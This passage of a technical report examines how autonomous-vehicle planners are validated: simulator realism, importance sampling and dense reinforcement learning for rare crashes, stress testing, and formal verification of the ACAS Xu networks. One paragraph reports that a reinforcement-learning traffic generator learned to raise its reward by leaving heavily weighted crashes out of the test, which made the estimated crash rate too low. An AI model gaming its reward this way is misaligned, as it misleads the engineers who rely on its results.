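SafeDrive had the best collision score but ranked only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful, because they also report using scoring rules that exclude slow driving from the driving score and allow more time for each route.

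Open-loop tests are more useful for comparing versions of the same planner than for comparing different planners. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research that found closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell within one family of models, but this relationship did not hold across different designs.

### How to tell whether a simulator is realistic

A closed-loop score is only as reliable as the simulator that produced it. The simulated sensors have to give the planner the data real sensors would, other road users have to behave realistically, and the results should agree with those on real roads.

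Cao and colleagues tested a planner trained only on real images by giving it rendered versions of the same views. Its perception score, which measures how well it maps roads, walkways and vehicles, fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When they moved the viewpoint off the human driver's path, perception hardly changed, at 36.9, but planning fell to 44.2. Most of the drop in planning therefore seems to come from the planner's difficulty in recovering, and little of it from flaws in the images.

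This is good evidence for one planner in the scenes the researchers kept. They had discarded recordings with water droplets or glare on the cameras, along with reconstructions that looked poor. The test therefore provides little evidence about driving in rain or into a low sun, when a planner may most need testing.

The behaviour of other road users is harder to get right. In nuPlan, vehicles that repeat their recorded movements will drive into a car that has slowed down unexpectedly, while vehicles that react keep to the centre of their lanes and are unrealistically passive. The human driver's recorded path scores 94 among the original traffic but 80 among reacting traffic, probably because the driver was responding to vehicles that now move differently. That 14-point drop is larger than the gap between many competing planners.

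Learned simulators, or world models, could help with both problems. These networks, such as the Waymo World Model, are trained on driving data to predict what happens next when the car takes a particular action. Developers can use them to produce situations that were never recorded. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, warn that the predictions drift over long periods and may include things that should not be there. The cause is similar to that of the planner's problem, since a world model builds each prediction on its previous ones and its errors accumulate. Even a realistic-looking video can be wrong in ways that affect safety. If a pedestrian fades from the scene as the car approaches, the planner will pass a test it should have failed.

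Testers can also go wrong when the simulator is accurate. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many tests create situations no car could handle, such as another vehicle cutting in too close for the car to brake in time. Testers can't learn anything about the planner from such a failure. The researchers also tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most could pass a difficult test and then fail an easier version of it. Testers usually assume this can't happen, because the assumption lets them skip the easier cases.

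The strongest check on a simulator is whether its results match driving on real roads, and the published evidence on this is limited. Cao and colleagues measured how well their method predicts nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. It explained 80 percent of the variation between planners, compared with 70 percent for the best open-loop method. The planners received true object positions, so the study tested the scoring method and not the rendered images. It also compared one simulation with another, and Cao and colleagues do not claim any correlation with real driving. A few recent papers include tests in real vehicles, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that their results are hard to compare because they use different cars, sensors, situations and measures.

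A company with its own fleet could do better by running the same software in the simulator and on the road, then comparing how often the car brakes hard or comes too close to someone. These events are common enough to count within a few thousand miles. Deaths are so much rarer that checking a simulator's predicted death rate directly would take the hundreds of millions of miles of driving that simulation is supposed to avoid. Anyone who estimates crash probabilities in simulation therefore has to assume that a simulator that predicts hard braking accurately also predicts fatal crashes accurately.

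## Simulating rare crashes with dense reinforcement learning

A good car rarely crashes in simulation, so its crash rate would be hard to measure even with a perfectly realistic simulator. As with deaths on the road, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes.

For an error of 10 percent, the tester needs about 100 crashes, which takes 100/p trips. If p is one in a million, that is 100 million trips, nearly all of them uneventful. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) took 26 hours to simulate 2,000 short manoeuvres of a commercial self-driving truck. At that speed, 100 million manoeuvres would take about 150 years, although a company could divide the work among many computers.

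### Importance sampling

Testers can save most of this time with importance sampling, which means making dangerous situations more common in the test than on the road and then weighting the results back to their real frequency. Let x stand for everything other road users do on a trip, P(x) for its probability in natural traffic, and q(x) for its probability in the test. The crash rate is

P(A) = Σ P(A | x) × P(x) = Σ P(A | x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

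The first sum is an average over natural trips. The second is an average over test trips in which each crash counts as W(x) = P(x)/q(x) crashes. For example, if a dangerous cut-in happens on one natural trip in 10,000 but on one test trip in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The tester draws n trips from q and computes

estimate = (1/n) × Σ P(A | xᵢ) × W(xᵢ)

where P(A | xᵢ) is simply 1 or 0 if the tester records whether the car crashed. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment. The one condition is that q(x) must be above zero for every situation that can lead to a crash in natural traffic.

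In the ideal case, every crash has the same weight. If p is one in a million and the test traffic makes the car crash on 10 percent of trips, each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁵. The relative standard error is then

√(0.9 / (0.1 × n)) = 3/√n

and it reaches 10 percent after only 900 trips.

In practice, the weights vary between trips, and the variance of the estimate depends on their squares. For a single trip, the variance is the average over test trips of P(A | x)² × W(x)², minus P(A)². If the test traffic produces a kind of crash less often than real traffic does, that crash has a weight above 1, which is more than a million times p when p is one in a million.

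### Crashes that the test leaves out

Suppose half of the car's crashes happen when another vehicle cuts in and half when another vehicle runs a red light, so each kind has a natural probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. In the test traffic, vehicles cut in so often that 10 percent of trips end in that kind of crash. But they run red lights a hundred times less often than real drivers do. Red-light crashes therefore have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ and a weight of 100, and they add 5 × 10⁻⁹ × 100², or 5 × 10⁻⁵, to the variance. For a 10 percent error the tester needs

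5 × 10⁻⁵ / (0.1 × 10⁻⁶)² = 5 billion trips

which is 50 times as many as ordinary simulation would take.

The tester would probably not notice. In 900 trips there would almost certainly be no red-light crash, and the cut-in crashes alone would give an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10 percent. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true rate over many experiments, but only because about one experiment in 220,000 would include a red-light crash and give an absurdly high crash rate of 11 percent.

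If vehicles in the test never run red lights, q(x) is zero and running more trips only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. Testers can check that the weights average 1 over all test trips, but leaving out situations that occur on one trip in a million changes that average by only a millionth.

If half of the trips use natural traffic, no weight can exceed 2, so the tester never needs more than twice as many trips as in ordinary simulation. But 450 natural trips would have only a 0.02 percent chance of including a red-light crash, so the test would almost certainly still miss those crashes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) instead trains several samplers and mixes them, because a good sampler often has to cover several separate kinds of failure. This helps with the kinds that at least one sampler finds.

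### The curse of rarity

Busy traffic makes it hard to design a good sampler by hand. The weight of a trip is the product of the ratios for every manoeuvre at every moment, so the effects of small changes to the traffic compound. If the changes raise the average squared weight by 10 percent every tenth of a second, it reaches about 14,000 (1.1¹⁰⁰) after ten seconds and 190 million after twenty. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives this exponential growth as the reason most earlier methods worked only for short scenes with few vehicles.

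A neural network could learn where to intervene, but what Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity makes it hard to train. Crashes and near misses are so infrequent that most data contain almost no information about them. Training adjusts a network based on an average over many samples, so if only one sample in a million is informative, the other 999,999 mostly add noise.

Suppose a share ρ of the samples is informative, and the rest are equally noisy but cancel out on average. Liu and Feng show that using all the data then gives at least 1/ρ times the variance of using only the informative samples. If one sample in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as high.

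One remedy is to train only on the informative samples, which requires identifying them. They have to include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also has to learn which actions avoided a crash. Even a recording of a crash usually contains long stretches in which nothing relevant happened.

### Training traffic to test a car

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this remedy at the University of Michigan in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They describe the cost of validating safety as a critical bottleneck in developing and deploying automated cars.

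They began with SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Its standard drivers never crash, so the researchers replaced them with models fitted to recordings of everyday driving. Every tenth of a second, a vehicle can change lanes left or right, or choose one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. The models give each choice a probability, and sampling from them produces the natural traffic, P(x).

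The test traffic departs from natural driving as little as possible. At each step, a formula identifies the vehicle that could most easily cause a crash within about a second, and the manoeuvre that would do it. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.1 and 99.9 percent. The vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their natural proportions, and every other vehicle drives naturally. Natural driving has a ratio of exactly 1, which helps to keep the product of ratios from becoming extreme.

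The network learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward is zero for a trip without a crash, and a crash brings a penalty proportional to its weight. The penalty is therefore small if the test traffic makes that kind of crash common, and large if the test traffic makes it rarer than it is in reality. Maximizing the average reward minimizes the variance of the estimated crash rate.

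Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even at a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and earned 20 points for each crash. The researchers then kept only the critical states, the moments when another vehicle's choice could noticeably change the chance of a crash. This removed 80.5 percent of trips entirely and 99.3 percent of all time steps. They joined the remaining steps so that the reward for a crash passed directly from one critical moment to the one before it. In one of the resulting crashes, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second vehicle changed lane and caused the collision. Dense reinforcement learning skips the 28 uneventful steps in between and treats the two manoeuvres as consecutive.

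The researchers also found that a network can learn to leave crashes out of the test. When it generated its own training data, it could not discover crashes that its current traffic did not produce. It could even improve its reward by no longer producing crashes with large weights, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The researchers solved this by collecting all training data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1 percent of the time. This works if the formula detects the danger, but crashes that it misses would still occur in training only about as often as in natural traffic.

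### The speed-up and the evidence for it

Feng and colleagues measured how many trips they needed for the 90 percent confidence interval to fall within 30 percent of the estimate. Ordinary simulation needs about 30 crashes to reach this precision.

| Setting | Trips needed in natural traffic | Trips needed in test traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
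| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the method reduced the simulated driving needed for testing from about 47 million miles to 23,000. These figures exclude the simulation used to train the network. However, the researchers reused one trained network to test a second model of an automated car and still sped up testing about 1,000 times, so a developer could spread the training computation over many tests.

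A check of the two-lane result used 234 million trips in natural traffic, where the crash rate was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per trip, or about 37 crashes. In 3.15 million trips through the test traffic, the car crashed about 10,000 times, and after weighting, the rates agreed for each type of crash. This is good evidence that the method did not miss most of the crashes. But with only 37 natural crashes, the comparison has a margin of error of about 27 percent, so it could easily fail to show that the method had missed a type of crash that made up a tenth of the total.

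For the track tests, the researchers used a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system. As the sedan drove around the track, the simulator added virtual vehicles to the traffic. It sent their positions by radio and drew them into the camera images. This let the researchers simulate crashes with a real car without hurting anyone.

The headline speed-up of up to 100,000 times comes from these tracks, where the traffic was less realistic. With the original traffic model, the researchers would still have needed about 10,000 laps, too many for a university group, so they switched to two standard formulas for following other vehicles and changing lanes, with some randomness added. They did not drive the 25 million laps in natural traffic that they used for comparison.

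The 25 million figure implies a crash rate of about 1.2 per million laps. If each test was one lap of the 4 km highway track, the car would crash about once every 2 million miles. The paper quotes a human crash rate of 1.9 per million miles, which would make Autoware about four times safer than an average American driver. Feng and colleagues do not claim this, and 156 laps among simplified virtual vehicles do not support it. The estimate may be accurate for that track and traffic model, but it gives little idea of how often the car would crash on a public highway.

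### Subset simulation

Subset simulation estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For a crash probability of one in a million, a tester might proceed as follows:

1. Run 20,000 trips in natural traffic and rank them by how close the car came to hitting something.
2. Keep the closest 10 percent.
3. Make small random changes to these trips, accepting only changes that leave the car at least as close to a collision, until there are 20,000 trips again.
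4. Repeat until the trips that remain are crashes.

Each level has a probability of 0.1 given the level before it, so six levels give

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

This takes about 120,000 trips instead of 100 million. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *SCARCE* that the method depends on a good measure of closeness to failure. Distance would be a poor measure for red-light crashes. If a driver runs a red light and passes 20 metres in front of the car, the trip ranks as safe and the tester discards it at the first level. The tester then has no similar trip from which to produce the crash at later levels.

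SCARCE learns the measure from labelled examples of normal operation and failure. On misread handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of conventional subset simulation. But the developer of a safe car would have few failures to label, and recognising digits is much simpler than driving in traffic.

### Searching for failures without measuring their rate

A tester who wants to fix a car's faults may only need examples of failures. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Warner and colleagues applied it to the truck planner in a scenario where another vehicle cut in ahead. They added random errors to the position that the planner received for the other vehicle. The search received a higher reward for more probable errors and a penalty if the trip ended without a collision.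 The penalty was larger if the vehicles had stayed far apart.

Ordinary simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, for about two cents of computing each. That percentage is how often the search succeeded. Judging by the 2,000 ordinary runs, the truck's actual failure rate could be anywhere below about 0.15 percent. The search also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, which engineers call mode collapse.

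The researchers compared it with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. They repeatedly retrained the diffusion model on the most dangerous 30 percent of its own output. The diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and involved much more probable errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

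Warner and colleagues used sensor errors at the limit of what a specification would allow, rather than measured errors, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the results suggest. This argument has a gap, because their model draws each error independently. In this model, the chance that 20 readings in a row are all wrong in the same direction by at least two standard deviations is about 10⁻³³. Real detectors make persistent errors, such as failing to detect a vehicle for about 16 seconds, but a search that favors probable errors would tend to avoid them because the model makes them so improbable.

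### Generated crash scenarios in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses generative models to simulate whole groups of vehicles. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) starts with a diffusion model of normal traffic. It selects the few vehicles that interact most dangerously with the car and steers them towards a collision, while penalising departures from normal behaviour. This method found 9 percent more collisions than the best earlier methods on nuScenes and up to 21 percent more on nuPlan. Retraining the planner on the generated scenes made it more robust.

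The penalty is closely related to importance sampling, since it equals the average of −ln W(x) over the generated scenes. A heavily penalized scene therefore has a tiny weight. But a list of collisions with small penalties does not give a crash rate. To get one, a tester would have to calculate the weights and show that the steering had not left out other kinds of crash.

A learned traffic model can leave out crashes before anyone starts steering it. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compared its method with a standard predictor over 1,000 simulated runs each. The predictor kept only the six most likely patterns from its training data, so it underrepresented rare and dangerous behaviour.

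An engineer trying to improve a planner also learns little from many generated crashes, because other vehicles caused them. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 crashes produced by one testing tool, AV-Fuzzer, in which other vehicles were to blame for 151. In another experiment, with randomly placed vehicles moving at constant speed, the other vehicles caused all 1,109 crashes. A crash-rate estimate can still include such crashes if they are weighted so that each kind counts only as often as it happens in natural traffic. They are relevant to that estimate because passengers can die in a crash that was someone else's fault.

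### Whether simulation can replace driving

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with their natural-traffic simulation. They write that results in this simulation can represent a car's safety in the real world because the traffic model is based entirely on real driving data. But if the simulation has the wrong frequency for a manoeuvre, the estimate will be wrong too. Suppose real drivers make a deadly cut-in on three trips in a million and the model's drivers make it on one in a million. Every weight for those crashes is then a third of what it should be, and running more trips narrows the confidence interval without correcting the error.

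These errors are hard to detect because importance sampling concentrates on the behaviour that appears least often in the recordings. In 2022, some months before the Michigan experiment was published, Liu and Feng warned that the curse of rarity also makes dangerous driving hard to model, and that even a small absolute error in such a low probability could be fatal.

The form of the model matters as well as the amount of data. In Feng and colleagues' equations, a driver's next manoeuvre depends only on the vehicles' current positions and speeds. If such a model gives a driver approaching a stopped car a 10 percent chance of not braking in each tenth of a second, the chance of not braking for three seconds is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Real drivers often look at their phones for three seconds, and the operator in Tempe looked away for about five. Such a model can closely match drivers' average behaviour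 and still almost never produce a distracted driver.

Engineers commonly divide a driving scenario into six layers. The experiment covered two of them, moving vehicles and road layouts, but not others such as weather and temporary changes like roadworks. The researchers say they could add more layers with enough data, but that would not help with events that nobody thought to model. Adding camera and lidar data would require a realistic sensor simulator.

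One large advantage of simulation over test driving is that ordinary cars can supply the data for a traffic model. To show with 95 percent confidence that a manoeuvre occurs on fewer than one in a million 400-metre trips, a developer needs about 3 million recorded trips without it, or 750,000 miles. Americans drive even 275 million miles, the distance in RAND's simplest test, in less than an hour. The recordings also remain useful when the developer releases new software, whereas test miles may not. However, the recordings would have to capture the behaviour in enough detail, and people may drive differently around automated cars.

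Records of real crashes can fill some of the gaps. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which retrieves records of human crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. This should make the simulated crashes more realistic, but the tester still needs to know how often each kind happens. CrashSim also cannot supply crashes that only an automated car would have.

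Liu and colleagues propose that an independent tester combine two methods. One is a statistical test like the Michigan experiment, which can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The other is a fixed set of scenarios, similar to a human driving test, in which the car must handle situations such as cut-ins at several levels of risk. A required red-light scenario would reveal a weakness that the statistical test missed, but could not measure how often that weakness causes crashes.

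### Provable probabilistic safety

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, accept that simulation alone may underestimate risk. Feng led this work too, and Henry Liu is also among its authors, so the criticism comes partly from the people who developed the method. They think it is impractical to prove that a complex system never fails. Their alternative, provable probabilistic safety, is to prove that its failure rate is below a chosen threshold θ. It is enough to show that

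simulated failure rate + statistical error + system gap + environment gap < θ

The statistical error comes from running a limited number of trips. The system gap is the error in the failure rate caused by the simulated car behaving differently from the real one, and the environment gap is the error caused by differences between the simulated and real surroundings. Suppose θ is one failure in a million trips, the simulated rate is 0.4 in a million and the statistical error is 0.1 in a million. The developer then has to prove that the two gaps together are below 0.5 in a million.

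Importance sampling can make the statistical error very small, but it does not reduce the other two terms. He and colleagues suggest estimating the gaps by comparing simulated and real scenarios, and improving the simulation where the two differ most. For behaviour that depends strongly on the car itself, such as people deliberately trying to defeat its safety measures, they would assume a reasonable worst case. They describe this as a roadmap and acknowledge that the gaps are hard to calculate. A software update can change the car so much that the developer would have to repeat the proof, and the researchers know of no effective practical solution.

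The proposal still improves on reporting a simulated crash rate with only a statistical margin of error, because it requires developers to quantify how wrong the simulator might be. A regulator could then ask for the evidence behind that estimate.

He and colleagues would also use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system behaves safely in every situation within a defined set. The developer would then need to simulate only the situations outside that set. The researchers find that this reduces the statistical error but leaves both gaps unchanged, because situations in which the car never fails contributed nothing to them.

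## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Driving and simulation can only sample the situations that a machine will meet. Formal verification can show that a neural network behaves correctly for every input in a chosen region. Much of the research uses the same example, a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another.

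### A table compressed into 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for the certified computers on an aircraft. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2018) trained networks to imitate the table and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

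The system has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the speed of the system's own aircraft
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

ACAS Xu chooses between five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. It scores each advisory and selects the one with the lowest score.

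Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each takes the other five inputs and has 300 neurons in six layers, with about 13,000 parameters. The networks are an early research prototype, so a fault in them may not be present in any ACAS Xu system that flies.

### A proof with two neurons

To verify a network, an engineer writes a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. For example, the region could be every situation in which the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, and the condition could be that the network does not advise "clear of conflict". A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. The verifier may find one, prove that none exists, or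 run out of time.

Most of the difficulty of proving properties of these networks comes from their neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so every neuron is either on or off.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their verifier on a network with one input, x, and two neurons. In a version of this network, the first neuron outputs max(0, x), the second outputs max(0, −x), and the network's output, y, is their sum. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. There are four cases:

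- The first neuron is on and the second is off. Then x is at least 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- The first is off and the second is on. Then x is at most 0 and y = −x, which is at most 1.
- Both are on. This is possible only at x = 0, where y = 0.
- Both are off. This is also possible only at x = 0, where y = 0.

These four calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.9, the first case would produce a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

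In each case the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly even with many inputs. But each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons, has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Verifiers can avoid checking most cases separately by calculating bounds. In the example, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove that y is at most 1, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons never reach 1 together. If the verifier splits the region at x = 0, one of the neurons is always zero on each side, and the upper bound on y falls to 1. The best verifiers now split the problem this way, but only where the bounds are too loose.

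Reluplex uses bounds too, but its main idea is to let neurons temporarily break the on-off rule while it searches for a counterexample. It repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 percent of the neurons was often sufficient to settle all the others.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some of them on many networks:

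| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, undecided for 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3. If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
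| 4. The same, if the intruder is moving away but more slowly than the system's own aircraft | 42 | Proved |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network gives a particular advisory in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8. With a large vertical separation after a "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

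Of 171 combinations of a property and a network, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 undecided. Proving property 6 took 50 hours.

The 35 refutations of property 2 were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault, in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

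The proofs cover less than their descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies only to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, on an almost exactly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying fast. These conditions make up about one forty-millionth, by volume, of the input range for which the designers trained the network. Property 7 covers every distance, direction and speed in that range, but Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it.

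### Collisions in the closed loop

Even a network that satisfied all ten properties could steer an aircraft into another, because each property concerns a single advisory. In flight, the network issues a new advisory every second, and each resulting turn changes the situation for the next advisory. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advisories immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

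They rounded each situation to the nearest point on a grid before giving it to the network, which left finitely many situations to check. They then worked backwards, one second at a time, from every way the aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other at the same height. If they could trace such an encounter back to a start beyond the system's range of about 60,760 feet, the system had failed to prevent it.

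The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. When the researchers replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet.

Some of the failures may have been hard to avoid. In one, the system's own aircraft was slow, and the intruder reached it even though the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. More worryingly, in another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, but the network turned it back. In a third, a few seconds before the near-collision, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft and the angle giving its direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure.

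The researchers proved the system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 mph), which is faster than an airliner cruises. But the proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second. The researchers also found another failure of the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below the speed range covered by the proof.

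Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found, on average, 17 failures per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same height, but only about one per 21 million when the aircraft started at different heights. Even in 150 million same-height encounters, no failure occurred with the aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

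However, the backward search does not show how often failures would occur in real traffic. A collision-avoidance system can cause a few collisions and still prevent many more, and Julian's simulations suggested that the networks made the system safer overall.

### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

A proof can also be wrong because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0. Many verifiers don't model this rounding accurately, so they may prove that an idealised network has a property that the real one lacks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient way to find inputs for which a verified property fails. Katz and colleagues had limited the rounding errors in Reluplex, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

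Rounding was still a problem at this year's VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that whether a counterexample very close to the limit counts as a violation can depend on how the computer runs the network. The organisers therefore checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, which makes the verdicts repeatable but does not show whether they are right for the computer in an aircraft.

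Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 competition entries gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished program gave 955 of these answers, while the winner gave only one. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. The competition allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which originally took days.

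The 94 percent is a poor guide to how many networks engineers could verify in practice, because the people who propose the problems choose ones that suit the competition. Some remove the easy cases, but a deliberately simple verifier still solved 46 percent of the total. The networks also vary greatly in size:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
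| cersyve | Certifies that a small controller is safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises turns | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifies small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic signs | Recognises road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Generates images of a vehicle ahead and estimates its distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
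| VGGNet-16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the competition's networks grew every year from 2020 to 2022. The largest network in 2026, VGGNet-16, has been in use since 2022. It has only 18 problems, some of which change a single pixel.

Several of the perception models are much smaller than the originals. The ViT benchmark uses transformers cut to two or three layers, which classify only about 60 percent of images correctly. The object detector in the competition is a version of YOLOv2 with most of the network replaced by a much smaller one. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a one-megapixel camera produces images with about 370 times as many pixels. Many recent planners use vision-language models, which often have billions of parameters. The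 National Academies committee therefore still seems right that proofs do not scale to the perception models now in use.

Training a network to be easier to verify tends to make it less accurate. One of the competition's networks classifies 84 percent of small photographs correctly. For 66 percent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57 percent classified correctly and 35 percent proved.

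### No formula for a pedestrian

Even with faster verifiers, someone must still state the property to be proved as a formula. This is easy for "the intruder is straight ahead" in ACAS Xu, because the inputs include the intruder's direction. For a pedestrian detector, the corresponding property would be that whenever there is a pedestrian in the image, the detector finds them. Stating this requires a formula that separates images with a pedestrian from those without, using only the colour values of pixels. Nobody can write such a formula, and having one would largely remove the need for the detector.

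Researchers usually prove a different property, local robustness. They take one labelled photograph, x, and require the network to give the same answer for every image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

where ε is a small number, such as 1 on a scale of 255. This is precise enough for a verifier, but it covers very little of what happens on a road. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat, with a brightness of 40, stands in front of a pale wall with a brightness of 200. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the brightness at the edge of the coat changes by 160, so the new image is far outside the region. A benchmark called MetaRoom does include real camera movement, but a typical movement is a hundredth of a millimetre.

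The usefulness of a robustness proof also depends on the photograph it starts from. If the detector misses the pedestrian in that photograph, a proof that its answer stays the same only shows that it misses the pedestrian in all the neighbouring images too. Like ordinary tests, the proofs don't cover coats or postures that are missing from the photographs.

### Small controllers, image generators and probabilities

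Formal verification can still help with the parts of a machine whose inputs have a clear meaning. The cersyve benchmark combines a small controller, a model of how the machine moves and a certificate that marks certain states as safe. The verifier checks, for every state within set limits, that a machine in a safe state stays in one. Unlike the ACAS Xu properties, this check covers the closed loop of controller and motion model.

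Bak and Tran argue that rounding the inputs could make certification easier, because their method only has to run the network and so works for networks of any size. But it works only when the number of possible inputs is small. If each colour value in a 52-by-52-pixel image could take only two levels, the number of possible images would have more than 2,400 digits.

Proofs about a controller also assume that perception is accurate. In Tempe, a verified controller would still have received the prediction that the pedestrian was stationary and outside the car's path.

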